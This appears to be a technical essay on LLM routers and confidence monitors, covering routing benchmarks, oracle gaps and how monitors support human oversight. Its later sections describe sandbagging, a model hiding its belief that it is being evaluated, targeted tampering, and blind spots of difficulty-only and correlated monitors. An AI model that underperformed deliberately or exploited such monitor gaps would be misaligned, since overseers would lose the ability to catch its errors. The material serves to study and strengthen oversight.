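A model router is a confidence monitor that covers several models. For each question, it estimates the chance that each model will answer correctly and sends the question to the model with the best chance. Companies use routers mainly to save money, by sending cheap models the questions they can handle. Researchers also test whether routing produces more correct answers than any single model when cost doesn't matter.

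Raising accuracy this way requires model-specific information. Under the Rasch model, the strongest model has the best chance on every question. A router that uses only difficulty and overall ability would therefore send every question to that model and gain no accuracy over using it alone. If the models are equally able, the router can only choose at random.

Models A and B from the section on item response theory illustrate what a router can gain. Each answers 60% of the test correctly, but among the hard questions A is weak on theatre and B on history. Sending hard history questions to A and hard theatre questions to B would raise the score to 70%.

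The usual upper limit is an oracle, which uses the graded answers to pick a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. If A's and B's errors are otherwise independent, their oracle scores 77%. The last 7 points come from luck, which no router could predict from the question. Luck alone can create a gap between the oracle and the individual models. On the earlier two-level test, two equally able models with no specialties have an oracle score of 75%, 15 points above either model. With nine such models, the oracle scores 98%.

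### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Most of the methods work like an assessor that covers several models. Ignoring cost, the top five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of one another on average, and no difference between them was statistically significant. All were far below the oracle:

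| Benchmark | Models to choose from | Best router's accuracy | Points below the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 11.3 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 30.5 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 12.7 |
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 11.1 |

One of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbors, was among the top three on every benchmark. It finds the training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

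A router's gain over the best single model is a better measure of what it learned. On RouterBench, the best router beat the strongest model by only about 0.1 points. On EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, the gain was almost 7 points, so those routers must have learned something about where particular models do well.

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. The routers chose the top-ranked model far more often than any other, and their choices hardly changed on hard questions, where correct answers were spread more evenly across the models. Hard questions accounted for more than half of the oracle gap on every benchmark. This is partly due to how hard questions were defined. A question counted as hard mainly when the strongest model missed it and another model got it right, so a router that favors the strongest model is bound to do badly on hard questions.

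Some pairs of leading routers still picked different models on up to 70% of questions. In a typical pair, exactly one of the two choices succeeded on 10% to 23% of the questions where the routers disagreed. Each router made the successful choice about equally often, so their disagreements affected which questions they got wrong more than how many.

For Nine-by-30k, the researchers increased the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, tripled the size of the embedding model, and trained that model for routing instead of leaving it fixed. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. K-nearest neighbors matched their average using the same data and the larger embedding model, without training that model.

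### Ranking the models on a single question

Lu and colleagues also measured concordance, which is the chance that a router gives a higher score to a model that answers a question correctly than to one that answers the same question incorrectly. It is like an AUROC calculated across models instead of across questions.

Differences in overall ability can raise concordance, but question difficulty can't, because both models in each comparison face the same question. Under the Rasch model, when only one of two models is right, the probability that it is the stronger one is 0.73 if their abilities are one unit apart and 0.88 if they are two units apart. A router that always ranked the stronger model higher would reach these values without reading the questions.

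K-nearest neighbors had a concordance between 0.665 and 0.887, depending on the benchmark, and none of the 11 other routers beat it by more than 0.006. On Nine-by-30k, the expanded training raised the average to 0.680, from a previous best of 0.667. A fixed order of the models could produce values in this range. The natural baseline would rank the models by average accuracy, but Lu and colleagues compare the routers only with k-nearest neighbors. The concordance figures therefore show that the methods are equally good at ranking models, but they do not measure how much of any ranking depends on the question.

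### How much of the oracle gap is luck

If the oracle's lead came mostly from luck, routers would have little to predict, and the plateau would be weak evidence about their ability. Repeated runs can test whether luck explains the lead.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 recent models twice with identical settings, including a temperature of 0. At that temperature, a model picks the most probable token at each step, which should remove most of the randomness. Even so, 221 of the 4,116 marks (5.37%) changed between the runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. In the earlier two-level test, where chance decided every answer, 30% of the marks would have changed, so these models' results were mostly stable.

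An oracle magnifies the remaining noise, because one lucky answer from any of the 14 models counts as a success. Lee therefore counted a model as correct only if it was right in both runs. Under this rule, the best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly and the oracle 274, a gap of 29. In the two runs taken separately, the gaps were 31 and 25, so the stricter rule made little difference. But a model that guesses at temperature 0 will often make the same guess twice, so the rule can't remove all the luck.

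Luck can account for much more of the gap when the models are nearly identical. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They gave each copy 16 attempts at each of 240 new problems and counted a problem as covered if the copy's success rate was at least 10%, which required at least two correct attempts. Choosing the best copy for each problem raised coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy.

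To estimate how much of this gap could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the 80 marks on each problem among the five copies. This produced an average gap of 9.6 points, about 85% of the original. A second version of the test also preserved each copy's total number of successes. It assumes that problem difficulty and model quality combine as in the Rasch model, so a larger gap than it produces would suggest specialties. Neither version found a significant excess at the 10% threshold. However, with 16 attempts per problem, each would have detected a real gap of about 5 points only half the time.

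Cakiroglu and colleagues also chose the best copy for each problem using eight of its attempts and scored it on the other eight, which reduced the gap to 2 points. Their main result shows how misleading an oracle can be, but little would cause copies that differ only in their random seed to specialize, so the result can't be applied to models from different companies.

For different models, the best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues. They had each of the nine models in Nine-by-30k answer each of the 5,000 test questions ten times, and marked a model correct on a question if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The best router's original accuracy was 68.4%, so about 93% of the gap between the router and the oracle remained. That share is approximate because they didn't rescore the router with the new marks.

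The fall would have been much larger if the differences between models were pure luck. If nine models each had a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly on every attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed on a single attempt would be 96%, but the chance that at least one would be right in most of ten attempts would be only 35%. The models in Nine-by-30k must therefore differ consistently on many questions.

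Some of these differences may not reflect what the models know. About two thirds of the test questions involve reading comprehension or question answering, and many of these are marked by how closely an answer matches the reference wording. A model might consistently lose marks on some of them because of how it phrases its answers.

### What the question reveals beyond the type of task

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing routers on equally able models. It had routers choose among 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each, so that size would not determine the choice. The questions came from 15 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. No model was best at everything. Four leading routing methods reached similar accuracy, close to that of a simple rule that uses the best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight.

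The routers may therefore have gained mainly by recognizing the kind of question. This would also explain why replacing a 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters made no significant difference, since telling a mathematics problem from a programming task doesn't require a detailed representation of either.

On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two leading routers chose a correct model 24.6% and 23.2% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice. But much of that advantage could come from picking the model that does best on each dataset.

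Task type appears to matter even more in Lee's results. Using one fixed model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29 questions in the gap, and seven of the other eight were programming problems. Also choosing separately for Korean, English and Hindi recovered two more, leaving six of the 294 questions unrecovered.

These shares are probably too high, because Lee chose and scored the models on the same questions. Each task type had only 42 questions (14 questions in three languages), so chance will account for some of the best model's lead over the other 13. Each task type also came from a single source, so the results can't separate skill at a task from success on a particular dataset.

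Lu and colleagues tested their routers on new questions and also found large gaps between the routers and the oracle within task types. In the four groups with at least 100 test questions, the best router scored 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle. Task type may therefore explain most of the routers' gains but not most of the oracle's.

Models do have stable differences, but current routers can predict little about them from the question beyond what the type of task shows. One possible reason is that, as with assessors, many of the differences are too narrow or scattered to learn from marked answers. Lu and colleagues' embedding models also had at most about 500 million parameters, so a larger model might detect more.

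The routing methods can exploit specialties when they can be identified from the question. In one control test, Cakiroglu and colleagues moved successes between copies so that a visible feature of each problem determined which copy was the specialist. A router recovered 7.9 points of a 14.6-point gap. When they combined five 7-billion-parameter copies with five 3-billion-parameter ones, the stricter test found real differences, but the routers they tried gained nothing.

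Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the beginning of a model's answer or its confidence after a first attempt. This might reveal problems that aren't visible in the question, but it would require running at least one model before choosing.

### Commercial routers and random choice

Commercial routers are judged differently because they also have to save money. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues sent their 800 evaluation questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings. They recorded which model each router chose, then ran that model themselves and marked its answers.

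The researchers' baseline chose Claude Opus 5 with a fixed probability and the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash otherwise, regardless of the question. Raising that probability raises the average cost, so they could match the cost of any router. None of the 14 router settings beat this random mix. They were 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points less accurate, and only the gap for vLLM Semantic Router, which the researchers had set up with their own training data, was small enough to be noise.

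Some of the routers didn't offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had come out less than two weeks earlier, so Wang and colleagues compared those routers with a random mix of two GPT 5.6 models instead. Several router settings then matched the random mix to within the noise, but still none clearly beat it.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the routers sent harder questions to stronger models. Across the 14 settings, the gamma between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's strength was between −0.16 and 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. The benchmark a question came from predicted the router's choice much better. On a scale where 0 means the benchmark gives no information about the choice and 1 means it determines the choice, 13 of the 14 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79. Routing by true difficulty would score about 0.2 to 0.3, because some benchmarks are harder than others.

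Some routers don't predict success on individual questions. OpenRouter's routers, for example, identify the type of task and favor the models that OpenRouter users have recently chosen for that type. The routers from Microsoft Azure and Not Diamond do estimate how well each model will answer, but among questions from the same source, their gammas were only between −0.08 and 0.10. If their choices reflect their estimates, those estimates barely track question difficulty, let alone gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

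Their choices may not reflect their predictions, however, because a router that balances accuracy against cost has little reason to send the hardest questions to the best model. Under the Rasch model, switching from a weak model to a strong one raises the chance of success by

σ(θ_strong − d) − σ(θ_weak − d)

If the two models have abilities of 2 and 0, the gain from using the stronger one is 46 percentage points on a question of difficulty 1. The gain is only 4 points on a question of difficulty 5, which both models will probably miss, or one of difficulty −3, which both will probably get right. A router with perfect predictions would therefore pay for the stronger model on questions of middling difficulty.

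Answer length creates another conflict. Questions with longer answers tend to be harder, but they also cost more to send to an expensive model because providers charge by the token. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a router sent a fifth of the questions to the expensive model. Choosing the questions with the shortest expected answers instead of the hardest ones lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points and cost 1.5% as much. Five of the commercial settings sent questions with longer answers to cheaper models more often.

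A simulated router with perfect knowledge of question difficulty didn't beat the random mix. Wang and colleagues had it send the hardest questions to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash, and at three levels of spending its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the random mix's. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less, so there was little to gain from choosing between them. When they replaced Gemini with a much weaker model, the router was 1.9 to 6.4 points less accurate than the random mix, because the hardest questions also tended to have the longest and most expensive answers. A commercial router's failure to beat the random mix is therefore weak evidence that it predicts success badly.

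Routing accuracy can also fail to reflect model-specific knowledge that would be useful to a monitor. Suppose one model is three units stronger than another on the Rasch scale, but on musical theatre the strong model is 1.1 units below its overall ability and the weak one is 1.1 units above its own. The strong model still leads by 0.8 units on theatre questions, so even a perfect router that ignores cost would never switch to the weak one. A monitor for the strong model would still need to account for the weakness, because the model will fail more theatre questions than expected from its overall ability and the questions' difficulty.

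## What the evidence means for using monitors in oversight

A monitor that tracks only question difficulty can be useful for some kinds of oversight but not others. Suppose the target gives 1,000 answers on the two-level test from the section on item response theory. Of the 500 answers to easy questions, 50 are wrong, and of the 500 to hard questions, 350 are wrong. A difficulty-only monitor scores every easy question 0.9 and every hard one 0.3, and the operator sends the low-scoring half to human reviewers. If the reviewers spot every mistake, they catch 350 of the 400 errors, compared with about 200 if they reviewed a random half.

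The developers then update the target, and its accuracy on easy questions falls to 70%.

| Questions | Monitor's score | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy, accepted without review | 0.9 | 50 | 150 |
| 500 hard, sent to reviewers | 0.3 | 350 | 350 |

The monitor's scores stay the same because its only input is the question. Three times as many errors now pass the monitor, and the share of all errors that reviewers catch falls from 87.5% to 70%. Reviewers don't notice the change, since the answers they receive are as good as before.

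### Uses that tolerate a difficulty-only monitor

One such use is abstaining, where a system declines to answer questions with low scores. In the example, before the update, the system would answer only the easy half, which would raise its accuracy from 60% to 90%, but it would also decline 150 hard questions that it would have answered correctly. Another use is setting review effort. The operator can use the scores to estimate 500 × 0.1 + 500 × 0.7 = 400 errors and plan for roughly that much correction work.

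Model-specific knowledge helps mainly when reviewers don't have time to check every hard answer. Suppose model A from the earlier example answers 250 hard history questions, getting 50% right, and 250 hard theatre questions, getting only 10% right. If reviewers can check 250 answers, a difficulty-only monitor gives them a random half of the hard answers, which contains about 175 errors. A monitor that has learned A's weakness in theatre gives them the theatre answers, which contain 225 errors. If reviewers can check all 500 hard answers, they find 350 errors with either monitor.

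Xiao and colleagues used their generalized correctness model, the monitor trained on eight models' records, to decide when to abstain. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, it allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama3-70B's own probabilities did, and 10.8% more than a monitor trained on a single model's record. It read the full responses, so some of this gain came from grading the answers. It scored about 3,500 responses in 7.3 minutes.

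### Uses that require more

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things effective monitoring can detect. Of these, a confidence monitor covers only mistakes, because an AI agent can exceed its permissions and still produce a correct result. A monitor that tracks only question difficulty also misses mistakes caused by a change in the target, such as the faulty update above.

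Tampering can be harder to notice than a faulty update because it may affect only one topic. Suppose somebody alters the target so that it fails all 25 easy questions about a particular drug, when it would normally miss two or three. Its overall accuracy falls by only about two percentage points, and a difficulty-only monitor still gives each of the 25 questions a score of 0.9.

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it could, for instance when it detects a test of its abilities. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a check for this. A program gives the target model 20 tasks, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it. A judge model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the check flags the target if the label lowers the average rating by more than 1.5 points. Both versions use the same tasks, so task difficulty cancels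 out, as question difficulty does on a disagreement subset. A monitor that tracks only difficulty would predict equal results in both conditions. The check already uses equal results as its baseline, so such a monitor would add nothing to it.

Steinhardt's larger plan, from the research organization Transluce, is to train an overseer using many experiments on a single model. Each experiment would change the model's prompt, weights or hidden states and record the result. A program can generate as many experiments on a narrow behavior as needed, whereas assessors usually have too few graded answers to learn the narrow gaps in a target model's knowledge. The plan dates from July 2026, and Steinhardt expects many of its details to change.

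Choosing between two similar models also requires model-specific knowledge, as the section on routers explained.

### Advantages of a monitor that ignores the target

An assessor never receives the target's answer, so it doesn't depend on the target's honesty, and the target can't raise its score by sounding confident. Self-assessment relies on the target's cooperation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This design is reasonable for detecting misuse by users, but the target's own report is weaker evidence when the target itself might be underperforming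 on purpose.

A monitor's estimates of difficulty also carry over to new models. In the swap tests, Xiao and colleagues' monitor ranked the answers of models missing from its training data about as well as monitors trained on those models did. Training on many models' records also helps beyond quiz questions. On Spider, a test of turning requests into database queries, a monitor trained on several models' records had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.838 for one trained only on that model's record.

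If a new target is stronger or weaker than earlier ones, the operator has to raise or lower the overall level of the monitor's scores, which takes relatively few marked answers. In the two-level test, an operator who marked 100 answers, half of them to easy questions, could estimate the target's overall success rate with a standard error of about four percentage points.

The third advantage is that a fixed expectation lets the operator detect a decline by having some of the answers checked. Suppose the operator in the review example also has people check 50 randomly chosen answers from the accepted half. About five should be wrong. Investigating whenever ten or more are wrong would catch the degraded target in 96% of such checks and raise a false alarm in about 2.5% of checks on a target that hasn't degraded. The sample has to come from the accepted answers, because the target's accuracy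 on the reviewed half hasn't changed.

Comparing the target's accuracy with the monitor's average score also helps distinguish a decline in the target from a shift to harder questions. If users start asking hard questions 70% of the time, the healthy target's accuracy and the average score both fall from 60% to 48%. After the faulty update, accuracy falls to 50% while the average score stays at 60%. An operator who tracked only accuracy would see similar declines in both cases.

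This warning has several weaknesses. Assessors estimate difficulty poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question, so a gap can also mean that the monitor is wrong. Running the previous version of the target on the same questions would help tell these cases apart. A random sample of 50 answers would probably miss the tampering with the drug questions, because the tampering would raise the expected number of errors only from 5 to about 7. If developers keep retraining the monitor on recent marks, its predictions will fall with the target's performance and the gap will close. A monitor trained on a target that was already underperforming would also predict the low results, so no gap would appear. Training the monitor on other models' results would avoid this.

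### What recalibration can and can't repair

Adjusting a monitor's scores to match recent results fixes some of these problems but can't add information the scores lack. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that scores every answer 0.8. Exactly 80% of the answers are correct, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, yet anyone who looked at the questions could predict the failures.

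They split the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, into three parts:

Brier score = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the randomness that remains when the monitor uses all available information. Hidden information is the variance in the true chance of success among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the average squared gap between each score and the success rate of the answers that receive it. Recalibration changes only the mapping error.

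The review example shows both kinds of problem. After the faulty update, easy questions have a score of 0.9 but a success rate of 70%, so the mapping error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Lowering the score to 0.7 removes this error. With model A as the target, the hard questions all score 0.3, but A's true chances of success are 0.5 on history and 0.1 on theatre. The hidden information is also 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and adjusting the 0.3 score cannot reduce it.

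Dey and colleagues also found that a better Brier score doesn't necessarily lead to better review decisions. One reason is that recalibration usually preserves the order of the scores, so reviewers who always check the 500 lowest-scoring answers will usually check the same 500 after recalibration.

### When two models accept the same false claim

A monitor that judges answers can detect a faulty update as long as it doesn't share the target's mistakes. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build AI monitors from their own internal models. These monitors are now the main oversight of AI agents working inside the companies. Shared mistakes are a particular concern here because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agree more on errors.

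Gorbett and colleagues derive the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. Over many false claims, the averages of E₁ and E₂ are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

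false-agreement rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The rate at which two models both accept a false claim is the rate expected if their errors were independent, plus an addition from correlated errors. The total can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. For example, two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but could both accept as many as 5% if their errors were correlated.

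Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their false-agreement rate is 0.04 + 0.048, or 8.8%. If both models improve to an error rate of 10% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, the false-agreement rate still falls, to 6.4%. But the second model now rejects only 36% of the false claims that the first one accepts, down from 56%. Goel and colleagues raise this concern about stronger models with more similar errors.

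Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities with 15 open models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. They compared each model's probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this claim true?" with a probe on its hidden states. The models tended to say yes, and at their ordinary threshold, pairs of them accepted 30.2% of false claims. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as its probe did. These are the results for probes based on the difference between the average hidden states for true and false claims:

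| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False-agreement rate | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were about as correlated as those in the answers, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. The comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled claims and the models were not. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but hardly changed on a set of simple factual statements.

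Pairing models from different families barely helped. With these probes, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, while with logistic-regression probes it was 8.4% and 8.9% respectively. Choosing another family lowers the correlation, but this affects only the second term of the formula, and a difference in accuracy can easily offset it. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from checking who made the models. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that the errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, which no choice of family would change.

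These models judged fixed claims. When a monitor judges another model's answers, the two models' errors may be more correlated, because each answer already seemed right to at least one language model.

### A lower bound without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to mark claims as true or false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without marks, using pairs of opposite claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the false-agreement rate.

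Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The false-agreement rate is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models haven't both contradicted themselves. If both reject it, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth.

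The bound therefore works best on models that contradict themselves often. Across datasets, it accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement when the models answered at their ordinary threshold, but only 30% to 78% after the researchers removed the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the four datasets with opposite claims, it accounted for 5% to 39% of the probes' false agreement. The probes had trained on both claims in each pair, which made them more consistent but not always right. The bound would be zero for a perfectly consistent pair of monitors, however often both were wrong.

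Without making assumptions about which claims are true, the operator cannot use further statistics on the unmarked answers to raise the lower bound. If both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, their answers would be the same whichever claim was true. The method also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, so a badly worded opposite could make the bound too high.

A better monitor was more useful than a second one for finding particular shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that both models' probes had accepted. It worked as well with one model's hidden states as with both. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of claim it had trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. A logistic-regression probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on the task where the detector scored 0.82.

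### Monitors that read the target's hidden states

Developers have more reason to monitor hidden states as models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy hidden-state monitors. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort from fully explaining how networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

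Some of the newer tools turn hidden states into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

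That information could help explain why a model performs worse under evaluation, which a difficulty score can't do. This fits the earlier finding that a model's own network offers a larger advantage in predicting its behavior than in predicting whether its answers are correct. A model's hidden states may therefore be more useful for detecting deliberate underperformance than ordinary factual errors, which probes on another model detected nearly as well.

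Developers can also combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on hidden states as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

### Checks before trusting a score

Developers should run these checks on marked questions that they didn't use to build or adjust the monitor. If the target answers each question several times, they should count each question as one observation, because repeated answers tend to share mistakes. Dey and colleagues apply this rule in their tests.

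- Compare the monitor with a difficulty-only baseline built from other models of similar ability. If it has no lead, its AUROC may come entirely from recognizing hard questions.
- Score the monitor and the baseline again within narrow bands of difficulty. A monitor can look good on a whole test just because the test mixes very easy and very hard questions.
- Use the same monitor, unchanged, to predict an equally strong model. If it does just as well, there is no sign that it has learned anything specific to its target.
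- Score it on questions where the target and a similar model disagree. A result near 0.5 suggests that it has learned only what the two models have in common. If the monitor reads a peer's hidden states, the disagreements should be with a third model, to avoid reversing the peer's signal.
- Leave whole kinds of question out of the training data. A sharp fall on them suggests that the monitor had learned the usual success rate for each kind of test.
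- Run the target several times on each question. Otherwise, the developers might blame the monitor for failing to predict luck, or mistake a lucky answer for knowledge.
- Group the remaining errors by topic, question format and type of answer. In the minutes-and-hours example, the average outcome among the faulty answers is 0.8 below the score, which exposes a failure that the calibration error hides.
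- Plant a fault. Developers can train a copy of the target to fail on one topic, or secretly replace it with a weaker version, and keep the questions the same. If the scores don't fall where accuracy has fallen, the monitor can't be relied on to notice a faulty update or tampering.
- For a monitor that reads answers, reword the target's replies without changing their content. A large change in score means that the target could gain approval through its style.
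- Have people mark a random sample of the answers that the monitor approves, including answers to easy questions. This is the only item on the list that directly measures how many mistakes the target and the monitor share in actual use, including the consistent ones that pairs of opposite claims can't reveal.
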